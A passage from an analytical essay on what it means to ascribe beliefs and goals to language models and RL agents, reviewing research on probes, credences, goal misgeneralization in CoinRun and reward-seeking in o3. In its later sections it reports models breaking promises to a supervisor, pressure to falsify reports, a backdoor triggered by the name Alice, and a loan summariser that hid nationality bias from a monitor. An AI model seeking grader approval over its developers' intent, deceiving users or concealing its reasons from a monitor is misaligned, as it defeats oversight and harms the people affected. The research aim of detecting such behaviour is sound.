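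Role-play can even reverse a probe's scores. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) includes a conversation in which a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The probe's scores for general factual questions stayed roughly the same throughout, but its scores for questions specific to the conversation reversed, so that the factual answers scored as false. This is compatible with the small changes that Sturgeon and colleagues found, because a role may affect what a network registers about the topic of the conversation more than what it registers about physics. So one probe's scores can match the facts on some questions and the role on others.

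Researchers sometimes avoid this difficulty by choosing a believer in advance. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as what its helpful assistant says consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers ask the assistant each question five times and keep only the questions it answers correctly. A statement made in a role then counts as a lie if it contradicts the assistant's answer. This is a reasonable way to test a lie detector, but it assumes that the assistant's view is the model's own. And because the assistant answers all of these questions correctly, the test can't distinguish a probe for what the assistant believes from a probe for what is true.

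Herrmann and Levinstein propose stricter conditions in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). An internal state that represents belief should meet four of them:

- Accuracy: it tracks the truth on subjects the model knows about.
- Use: it affects what the model does.
- Coherence: its verdicts fit together, so that a sentence and its negation do not both score as true.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.

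No single condition is enough. For example, many patterns in a network may be roughly coherent but unrelated to belief. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four conditions. Large models did well on accuracy, and shifting their activity along the direction a probe had found changed their behaviour reliably. Training the probes on varied data gave directions that worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. This is fairly good evidence that large models have a state that works somewhat like belief. It doesn't show whose state it is, because a record of what the assistant character accepts could also meet all four conditions.

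A probe also doesn't settle what the belief is about. Suppose a probe gives a high score to "David Guetta is a DJ" and a low score to the same sentence with his other name, "Jack Back". The probe scores the network's response to particular words, so the high score may support the notional report that the model believes that David Guetta is a DJ. But it can't establish the connection to the man himself that a relational report needs. A sentence can even get a high score when its subject doesn't exist, since a probe could also give one to "The aether carries light", and there is no aether.

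### Candidates for the believer

It is not obvious what "the model" refers to in "The model believes that p." In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare several candidates for what has the beliefs, if anything does.

| Candidate | What it is | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | the weights and the calculation they define | it behaves very differently in different conversations |
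| Physical instance | a piece of hardware running the model | one conversation may use many machines, and one machine may serve many conversations |
| Virtual instance | the model as it runs in one conversation | its character can change partway through |
| Thread | one conversation, even if the company switches models during it | the new model has to form its own internal states |
| Instance-persona | the part of a conversation in which one persona is active | it begins with access to an earlier persona's states |
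| Model-persona | the mechanisms that produce one persona, wherever it appears | it is active in many conversations that share no memory |

Which beliefs we can report depends on whether we treat the model or the virtual instance as the believer. If sincere statements in two conversations contradict each other, the model could have contradictory beliefs if it is the believer, whereas if the believer is the virtual instance, the two beliefs would belong to different instances.

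The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that any believer lasts through a conversation with an AI. As Keeling and Street (2026) explain in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, he points out that a data centre in Vancouver may process one step of a conversation and a data centre in Virginia the next. He argues that only the written record connects the steps, so the companion who seems to be there throughout is an illusion.

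Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than the text connects them. While a model processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results and reuses them for each new word. If the conversation moves to another machine, the same model can rebuild nearly the same results from the text. To test whether the stored results matter, the researchers used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious. Asked ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then edited the stored results for its earlier replies without changing the text, and it called itself a "language model" every time. The experiment is small, but it is good evidence that the text is not the only link.

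Keeling and Street answer Birch differently. They argue that a character exists in the exchange between the user and the software, not inside any one model, so it can survive a switch to another machine or even another model. They start from interpretationism and hold that a character has beliefs if ascribing beliefs to it is part of the best way to predict the conversation.

They test this idea on people playing Dungeons & Dragons. Roberta plays a ruthless queen, and her friend Callum can predict the queen's next move from what the queen wants. But he can do at least as well by considering what Roberta wants and how she imagines the queen, and this also covers the moments when Roberta drops the pretence. Explaining the queen's moves doesn't require a second mind, so the queen has no beliefs of her own. They think a chatbot's character has no equivalent of Roberta behind it, because the underlying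 network has no unified psychology, so the character's own beliefs give the best explanation. They contrast the chatbot with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two users can check their predictions against a chatbot's replies, but two castaways could never check their theories of Wilson's mind against what he did next.

That argument works better for the assistant than for Darwin, because the assistant could be playing him. Beckmann and Butlin deny that there is a Darwin persona. They use "persona" only for stable characters that a model tends to settle into, such as the assistant or the malicious character seen in emergent misalignment, and they treat Darwin as a shallow role on top of such a character.

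The results of the challenge test support them. An assistant that knows modern science and is playing Darwin would have a reason to defend the claims that later turned out to be true far more often than the others, while someone who really held the views of 1882 would have no obvious reason to. But after open character training, the model defended most of its character's false beliefs and reasoned from them, so the case for a separate player behind Darwin is much weaker.

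## Sixteen questions about one patient: predicting a model's choices from one degree of belief

A health survey describes a 70-year-old man who is physically active, doesn't smoke, and reports no diabetes or high blood pressure. Suppose a language model puts the probability that he has chronic kidney disease at 15%. If that is its degree of belief, it should recommend screening him when told to screen anyone whose risk is at least 10%, but not when the cut-off is 20%. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models' answers are consistent in this way.

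They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 patients. They did the same for 500 situations from the party game Werewolf, in which most players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. The model read a game transcript and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf. The third set was 500 comparisons from social science experiments, and the model judged whether the average survey response would be higher in Condition A than in Condition B.

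Three of the 16 questions ask how likely something is: as a number, in words such as "somewhat likely", and as a choice among five ranges. The other 13 ask for a decision. One simply asks, for instance, whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 consist of four versions of each of these:

- Threshold: screen him if the probability of disease is at least 1/(r + 1).
- Error costs: failing to screen a sick patient is r times as bad as screening a healthy one.
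- Bet: gain r points if he has the disease, and lose one point if he doesn't.

The number r is 2, 4, 9 or 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. For someone who only wants the best result on average, the three framings are equivalent. For example, with r = 4 and a degree of belief p, the bet gains 4p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 20%.

### One number and sixteen answers

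Smolin and Wilder assume that for each case the model has one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as its degree of belief. These are the main equations that link z to the answers:

logit P(yes to question j) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

The logit of z is the logarithm of its odds, z/(1 − z). In the first equation, βⱼ sets how sharply the choice depends on z, and the two answers are equally likely when logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ. In the second, the model's stated probabilities are scattered around an average of z, and a larger φ means less scatter. The researchers estimated α, β and φ from some of the cases. For each new case, they inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

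Here is a simplified example. Suppose z is either 10% or 1/3 for a certain patient, and we start out thinking that these are equally likely. Suppose also that β is 2 for every threshold question and that the model follows the stated thresholds. The first equation then becomes:

odds of "yes" = (odds of z ÷ odds of the threshold)²

We now see one answer, a recommendation to screen at the 20% threshold. If z is 1/3, its odds are 1/2 and those of the threshold are 1/4, so the odds of this answer were 2² = 4, a probability of 80%. If z is 10%, the probability was only 16%. By Bayes' rule, the answer raises the probability that z is 1/3 from 50% to 83%, which changes our predictions for the other questions:

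| Answer to predict | If z = 10% | If z = 1/3 | Prediction before | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen at the 33.3% threshold | 5% | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Screen at the 10% threshold | 50% | 95% | 73% | 88% |
| Average stated probability | 10% | 33% | 22% | 29% |

The equations have to be restrictive, because a single number with enough decimal places can store any set of decisions. Its first 13 digits could record the 13 decisions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the link for each question could read off the right digit. Such a number would reproduce every decision, but a higher number would not mean that the model thought the disease more likely. Wilder makes the general point in a blog post that any behaviour looks rational if we ascribe strange enough beliefs and preferences, so we need some standard for how beliefs should relate to actions.

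Here a higher z must make "yes" more likely, and the stated probabilities must average to z. The answers must also be independent once z is fixed, so z must account for all the dependence between them.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, derived requirements of this kind for any agent that tends to choose what it expects to be best, even if it sometimes chooses at random. Its choices should shift in a consistent direction as its belief rises, and its belief should contain all the information about the outcome that affects its choices. If a model gives two groups of patients the same probability of disease but diagnoses it more often in the group that has it, the model's choices reflect information about the disease that its stated probability leaves out.

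That happened in all 16 combinations of model and medical task that they tested. Knowing the model's decision as well as its stated probability improved predictions of the true diagnosis by only about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Passing both tests would not prove that a model holds the belief it states, because a model that lied skillfully enough could also pass.

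### What the number predicts

For the most capable models, z predicted the held-out answers well in all three domains. When a model gave different answers about two cases, the predictions put them in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. They were much worse for less capable models, whose choices depended only weakly on z. Allowing two hidden numbers per case, or more flexible curves, barely changed the predictions.

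Smolin and Wilder then ran a more demanding test, checking whether the equations worked for new kinds of questions. They fitted the equations to two of the three framings and predicted answers in the third, for example predicting bets from thresholds and error costs. They did the same with the three domains, and then changed framing and domain together. For the best models, the predictions still ranked cases almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation, but for weaker models they became considerably less accurate. This is better evidence of belief than the first result, because a number that only summarised a model's habits with one type of question should not transfer so well.

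For the best models, one stated probability captured over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were also more affected by framing, and often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to follow the equivalent threshold. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model may still have degrees of belief, but not in a form that matches the probabilities in its instructions. That is plausible if its thresholds are shifted, but less plausible if its choices hardly depend on z.

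They also tested how much z changes while a model reasons. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write five separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, without asking for a number, and then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the answer. Answers given after one piece helped predict those given after another, but answers given after the same piece were usually better predictors of each other. So a degree of belief ascribed to the model in general can be wrong for a particular conversation, which matters for deciding which entity has the belief.

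For capable models, then, a report such as "The model believes to degree 0.3 that this patient has kidney disease" lets a reader predict what the model will recommend under instructions that nobody has tried yet. For an interpretationist, that is strong evidence that the report is true.

### Whether prediction is enough

A spreadsheet could also do well on the kidney questions by calculating a risk from the patient's age, weight and blood pressure and comparing it with each threshold. Its answers would be perfectly consistent because they would all come from the same calculated risk. The language models are far more flexible, since they can do this in three unrelated domains and follow instructions in ordinary English. But Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

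Belief may also require the right kind of internal state. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that nearly every theory of belief involves some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models represent the world, since the models' internal states carry information about it and affect what the models write. They are less sure about action, because a small change in a prompt can change a model's behaviour so much that it is hard to see the model as pursuing any goal. They call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires. A defender of that view could reply that each conversation creates a new agent, or that the varied behaviour serves a stable goal such as pleasing the user.

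Smolin and Wilder's results make instability less of a worry for the best models, at least across different kinds of question. The results don't show anything about internal states, where Goldstein and Levinstein think the question may be easier to settle. Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state with a certain content and causal role. On that view, researchers have an advantage with models that they lack with people, because they can inspect everything inside a model.

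In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that researchers should start with behaviour across many situations. They compare looking only inside a network to trying to discover flight by studying a single feather. They also say that a probe can't tell belief from acceptance, which means treating something as true for practical purposes. A climber may treat a rope as unsafe because a mistake would be fatal, without believing it is unsafe. Acceptance varies with the stakes, but belief shouldn't, so researchers have to change the stakes and see whether the behaviour changes.

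The 16 questions vary the stakes, since r changes how bad it is to be wrong. One z per case predicts the decisions at every level of r, even when the researchers infer z from questions that don't mention stakes. That fits belief better than acceptance. But Friedman and Duede want researchers to vary much more, including the conversation history and the tools available to the model. Single questions about a fixed text are a narrow sample.

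### Answering to norms

A different objection is that a belief must be open to criticism simply for being false. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that imagining is not like this. If I imagine being the head chef of a French restaurant, I haven't made a mistake. They argue that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, even if it builds an accurate model of the world, because its internal states only need to predict the text, whether or not it is true. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth a standard for those states, and then they may be beliefs.

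A state that should be true should also be consistent with other such states. People often break this norm, which makes them irrational, but a toaster is *arational* because the norm doesn't apply to it. On this view, a model could have beliefs despite its mistakes, and the spreadsheet's perfect consistency isn't enough to make it a believer. It is hard to say when training has made truth the standard. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters may reward answers they believe rather than answers that are true.

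Degrees of belief, or credences, have their own norms. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in both p and not-p. We can score the pair by adding up the squared distance of each credence from the truth (1 for a true proposition, 0 for a false one), so a lower score is closer to the truth. The total is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether p is true or false. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.50 either way. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that are closer to the truth whatever the facts turn out to be.

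Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how far 15 models depart from those laws. They asked the models about the next day's return on a stock and calculated how much a gambler could be sure to win by betting against the answers. In one especially bad case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two ranges that don't overlap, but 0.8167 to the two combined. Anyone who bought bets on the separate ranges and sold one on the combination would gain 0.0334 whatever happened.

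The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2% of the total stake for GPT-OSS-120B and 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the profit rose when the prompt included an irrelevant remark such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." When the researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions at once, instead of in separate conversations, the incoherence almost disappeared. Andrews and Sarkar note that they measured the coherence of responses, which may not match the coherence of any underlying beliefs.

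Coherence of this kind also differs from the consistency between beliefs and choices that the 16 questions test. Yamin and colleagues found that models doing well on one did not necessarily do well on the other.

### The same player under a second description

Smolin and Wilder chose the propositions and kept the descriptions fixed. All 16 prompts about a patient contain the same profile, and all 16 about Jamie contain the same transcript and the name "Jamie". Their results therefore support the notional report that the model believes, to some degree, that Jamie is a werewolf, but they can't show whether the model would have the same degree of belief about Jamie under another description. Models' answers to factual questions often change with the name used, so we can't assume it would.

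The missing test would use the same method with a second description. In one of the Werewolf games, the players speak in a fixed order and Jamie comes last, so "the player who speaks last in each round" also picks out Jamie. Researchers could ask the 16 questions about Jamie by name and then, in separate conversations, with that phrase in place of the name. They would infer z from the answers under one description and use it to predict the answers under the other. For comparison, they would also need a version that keeps the name and changes only the wording around it.

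If the predictions were as good across descriptions as within one, an ascriber could safely use either. If not, the model might be incoherent, or it might not have realised that the last speaker is Jamie. The laws of probability separate these possibilities. If Jamie is a werewolf and Jamie is the last speaker, then the last speaker is a werewolf. So for coherent credences:

|cr(Jamie is a werewolf) − cr(the last speaker is a werewolf)| ≤ 1 − cr(Jamie is the last speaker)

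A model with credences of 0.6 and 0.3 in the first two propositions is incoherent if its credence in the identity is 0.95, because the difference of 0.3 is more than 0.05, its credence that the identity is false. If its credence in the identity is only 0.5, it may be in Ruth's position with Hesperus and Phosphorus.

The credences in this test need care as well. Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in p from the probabilities of its possible answers to "Is it the case that p?":

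cr(p) = P(assent) ÷ (P(assent) + P(dissent))

They add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, such as "yes" and "sure". This deals with the problem, described in *Express Your Doubts* (2025), that a model's probabilities for different phrases can reflect how people usually express something as well as how likely it is. But the question also has to refer to Jamie, and the definition doesn't specify which words to use. If two descriptions of the same player produce different values, the formula has measured a credence under a description.

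Researchers could split a patient's profile into two records, one under his name and one under a hospital number. A model that isn't told that both records belong to the same man could reasonably have a different z for each, just as Ralph has different beliefs about the man in the brown hat and the man at the beach. If researchers add a line telling the model that the records belong to the same man, the two values should converge, because all the evidence now bears on both.

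Similar studies have changed the style of a description, but not how it picks out the patient. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh and Deka (2026) rewrote 1,000 medical cases in patients' voices without changing the facts, and 12 fairly small open models made 26% more errors. The gap halved when a model first rewrote the patient's account as a clinical summary. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) reports no such effect when a model receives the complete record at once. The models had used the patients' own words instead of medical terms, so a keyword count wrongly suggested that they had lost information. To avoid the same mistake, a redescription test would need to compare what the answers mean.

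Even a model that passed would give the same answers about an invented patient with the same profile. The patients in the survey are real, and each is causally connected to the prompt through the survey. If that connection is enough, the model may believe of a particular man that he has kidney disease. If the profile were invented, z would be the same, but the belief would not be about anyone.

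## The coin and the grader: ascribing goals to trained systems

Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother, but he did not want to marry his mother. The position after "wanted to" is opaque, like the position after "believes that", and existential generalisation fails there too, as the wish for a sloop showed. In the questions about kidney disease, the instructions stated what the model should aim for, so only its degree of belief was unknown. But when developers train a system by rewarding it, we have to infer its goal from its behaviour. If two descriptions pick out the same outcome throughout training, the system's behaviour during training can't show which of them describes its goal.

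### A coin at the end of every level

The standard example is the video game CoinRun, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how trained agents cope with new levels. A character starts at the far left of a level, and a coin lies at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin brings a reward. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by having it try out actions and making the rewarded ones more likely.

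Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still navigated competently to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

A follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), uses two reward functions to describe the problem. R is 1 if the agent gets the coin, and R′ is 1 if the agent reaches the right-hand end.

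| What the agent does | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Training level: runs to the end, where the coin is | 1 | 1 |
| Training level: dies on the way | 0 | 0 |
| Test level: runs to the end and misses the coin | 0 | 1 |

Training used R, but R′ would have given the same rewards on every training level. A program that seeks the coin and a program that seeks the end therefore do equally well in training, which can favour one only for some other reason, such as that it is easier to learn. Quine met the same difficulty when he tried to replace attributes with classes. Getting the coin and reaching the end are different attributes, but in training they have the same instances.

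An agent may run into the coin on its way to the end of the level, so counting coins is not enough to find out which goal it has. The trained agent in the follow-up study got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may mean only that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. When the coin was not in its path, the trained agent carried on to the right.

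### What the moved coin rules out

This is strong evidence against the report "The agent wants the coin". It is weaker evidence for "The agent wants to reach the end of the level", because the agent may have been heading for the wall, or just moving right. We could test the first alternative with a level that has a wall halfway along, and the second with a level that runs from right to left. As with the dog barking up the oak, we can rule out some descriptions without finding one that fits exactly.

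We could also defend the original report by ascribing a false belief to the agent. Perhaps it wants the coin but believes that coins are always at the end. Such an agent should turn back when it finds no coin there, if it can still learn from what it sees. We would also have to explain why it ran past a visible coin, perhaps by adding that it didn't recognise the coin. McCarthy's rule against ascribing more beliefs than we need counts against this defence, but the behaviour alone does not refute it.

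More varied training can produce an agent that does pursue the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels, and agents trained on a larger share of these levels were less likely to ignore it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough to produce agents that went for the coin wherever it was. But this doesn't tell us what the original agents wanted, and it doesn't distinguish between some descriptions of the new agents' goal. Taking the coin also ends the level, for example, so the new agents might be trying to finish early without dying.

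### Actions that earn reward and thoughts about reward

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models. An automated grader scores each answer, for instance by running tests on code. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, "do what the developers intend" and "do what the grader rewards" pick out the same answers.

A system trained in this way does not necessarily want reward, as Meinke (2026) explains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* by distinguishing reward-hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. A system is reward-hacking if it earns a high reward by doing something its designers did not intend. It is reward-seeking if it reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. A well-known game agent learned to spin its boat in circles for points, but it was not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a reward model. "High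 reward" is our description of what its actions achieved. Conversely, a model that decides not to cheat on a coding test because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it does exactly what its developers intended.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research (2026) looked for reward-seeking in OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. This definition depends partly on how the model thinks of its goal, so high scores alone can't show that a model meets it.

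Sometimes a model states the goal in its written reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes asking a version of o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered "4". But a model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down. It may also recognise that the prompt is a test, as when one model took the stated grader preference for a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead.

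### A substitution test for goals

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed before giving it a task. They trained it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers, written as if certain claims were true. The documents described what graders and others prefer, but did not show any AI model acting on those preferences, because the model being trained might have copied that behavior.

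Many of the claims were about programming style. In Python, a programmer can build a list with a one-line "comprehension" or with a longer "for-loop", and neither is more correct. Suppose a model starts writing comprehensions after learning that the grader rewards them. It might want to please the grader, or it might have inferred that users like comprehensions and want to please the users. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that European Union law required comprehensions, the model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions.

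Their solution was to train two copies of a model on opposite claims:

- Copy A learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops.
- Copy B learns that the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions.

The measure is the difference between the copies:

gap = rate of comprehensions in copy A − rate of comprehensions in copy B

A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader, and a negative gap means that it tends to side with users. (For most comparisons, the researchers used the logit of each rate, because a rate that is already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.)

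This works as a substitution test. In ordinary training, we could replace "what the grader rewards" with "what users want" in a report of the model's goal and still predict the same answers. After training on the documents, the two phrases lead to opposite predictions. Langosco and colleagues separated two descriptions by moving a coin. Here, only the model's beliefs changed, not any real grader's preferences, so a change in the model's behaviour shows which description matters to its choices.

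To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, they could correctly identify from the gaps whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did and the training had not fully reversed this. The method also worked on a version that another group, Redwood Research, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. That version's average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

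### Promises made by o3

Højmark and colleagues then tested four versions of o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so these were not the released o3. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against European law.

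Another experiment tested honesty instead of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could not finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
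| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any of the documents, the late version already broke its promise at about the 87% rate shown in the table. So the gap is large mainly because the copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty became much more honest. That copy also learned that the leadership wanted the task finished, so it was not simply obeying its developers. A similar gap appeared in a task where the model was under pressure to falsify official reports.

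These results come from one training run and may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model might only mean the set-up needs more work. So it is unclear whether Olmo differs from o3 or the test failed.

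### Why varied training may not help

More varied training may not make language models pursue what their developers intend, even though moving the coin around in training made agents pursue the coin. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

Each time the system in this model attempts a task, it either thinks about what will earn reward or relies on a skill suited to that task. Success makes it more likely to use the same approach again, including on similar tasks. If thinking about reward is more successful on average and carries over to other tasks at least as well as the specialized skills do, a wide enough variety of tasks makes it dominant, even if it was rare at first. In the model, improving one approach does nothing for the other. The model's author considers this unrealistic, so the hypothesis needs testing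 on real training runs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, could help with this because it presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

The coin and the grader also differ in a way that does not depend on the toy model. Researchers can design a level where the coin is not at the end, but they can't design a training task where the rewarded answer differs from the one the grader rewards, because the grader determines the reward. Better grading can bring the rewarded answers closer to the intended ones, but a model that always aims at the grader's approval will still fit the training perfectly. That is why Højmark and colleagues had to separate the descriptions in the model's beliefs.

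### This grader or whoever grades

"The model wants to please the grader" is ambiguous in the same way as "Ralph believes that someone is a spy":

The model wants that ∃x (x grades this answer ∧ x approves of it)

∃x (x is a grader ∧ the model wants that x approves of this answer)

The first report is notional and can be true of a model that would try to please whatever is grading it, even if nothing is grading it. The second is relational and ties the model to a particular grader. The grader used in training is a plausible candidate, because its scores shaped the model's weights. A grader the model has never encountered is more like the shortest spy. It may fit the description "whoever grades this answer", but nothing connects the model to it.

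To tell these goals apart, researchers would have to replace the grader. Suppose a model learns that its old grader still prefers loops but no longer scores anything, and that a new grader, which prefers comprehensions, will score the next task. A model with the notional goal should switch to comprehensions, while one that wants the old grader's approval should keep writing loops. Repeating the test with the graders' preferences reversed would control for a general liking for one style. The documents about o3 changed what the grader preferred but kept the same grader, so the results are consistent with both goals.

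Some signs suggest that the goal is notional. The model that answered "4" followed a grader it knew only from a stray block of data, though this is a single example the researchers picked. In a post about how models reason about oversight, OpenAI researchers note that models may use "training" and "evaluation" more or less interchangeably, which would be odd if they had one particular grader in mind. The argument that varied training favours reward-seeking also supports the notional reading. If different tasks have different graders, wanting to please whoever is grading helps on every task, while wanting to please one particular grader helps only on the tasks it grades.

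Even the notional goal may be too broad. In the discussion below *Physics of RL*, the author lists questions that a reward-seeking model might ask itself, including "What does the grader want?" and "What will update my weights?" In training, both questions lead to the same answers. They would lead to different answers if the model believed that a grader would score its work but that nobody would use the score for training. A model that cares only about changes to its weights would then have no reason to please the grader.

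### One action, two unknowns

So far we have treated the instilled beliefs as known and inferred the goal from them. But an action depends on both. The agent in the coin example might have been looking for its coin in the wrong place. Chalmers connects this with a philosophical project called radical interpretation. In David Lewis's version, we start with all the physical facts about a man called Karl and must work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words together. In Donald Davidson's version, we start with only the facts about Karl's behaviour.

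A simple formula shows how this affects the o3 results. Let g and u be how much a model cares about pleasing the grader and users. Let p and q be the probabilities it gives to "the grader prefers comprehensions" and "users prefer comprehensions". We can then represent its inclination to write comprehensions as:

g(2p − 1) + u(2q − 1)

If the documents work perfectly, copy A has p = 1 and q = 0, and the total is g − u, so a positive total means that the model cares more about the grader. But if the documents about the grader are more convincing, so that p = 0.9 and q = 0.4, the total is 0.8g − 0.2u. A model that cares twice as much about users, with g = 1 and u = 2, then gets 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and still sides with the grader. We would wrongly conclude that its goals favor the grader, when the total is positive only because it believes the documents about the grader more strongly.

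Something like this may have happened in individual cases. Højmark and colleagues quote part of the reasoning of a late version of o3 that had learned that the grader wanted single quotation marks and the leadership wanted double ones. The model recalled the grader's preference but not the leadership's, and used single quotation marks. We would expect this from a model that sides with the grader, but also from one that would have obeyed the leadership if it had remembered their preference.

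The rise over training is harder to explain in this way, but not impossible. If later versions absorbed all the documents better, any existing preference for the grader would have a larger effect, and the gap would grow without any change in goals. The flat results for users and leadership do not rule this out, because the gap between them would stay near zero if the model cared about them equally. Højmark and colleagues considered this explanation, along with the possibility that longer reasoning gives later versions more chances to remember the documents, and concluded that neither adequately accounts for the change. A growing tendency to seek reward therefore seems the most likely explanation, at least on these tasks.

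Evidence from inside a network could help show whether the model represented the grader when it chose. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of the grader. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model's activity away from this representation, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

### The dog at the door

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, are more pessimistic about ascribing goals to language models. They discuss strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. To decide whether a model is doing this, we have to know what it believes and wants, and they think that for current models there may be no definite answer.

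They draw a comparison with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe that it needs to go out, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, that suggests the second explanation.

Smith and colleagues argue that such judgements are harder to make about language models than about animals, particularly in simple conversations. Models readily play roles, so an apparent goal may belong to a character. A prompt can also seem to change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts an earlier one may still be honest. Finally, we know something about a dog's goals before we interpret any particular action, because it has a body that needs food and rest, whereas a model has no comparable needs.

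Models are easier to study in another respect. Nobody can make two copies of a dog that differ only in what they believe about their owner, but Højmark and colleagues did something close to this with o3. Smith and colleagues also recommend putting models in closely related situations that change their beliefs and seeing how their actions change.

One of their examples is a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. The model is probably just reacting to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything. If it were trying to deceive her, it should also give her wrong answers when she used another name and it knew who she was.

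Another example is a model that summarised loan applications for a second model, which decided whether to approve them. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe other applicants more critically. It may have wanted to get its preferences past the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of describing applicants of some nationalities harshly. Both would produce the same summaries in training. If the model believed the monitor was gone, the habit should continue unchanged, whereas a model that had been hiding its reasons could start to mention nationality openly.
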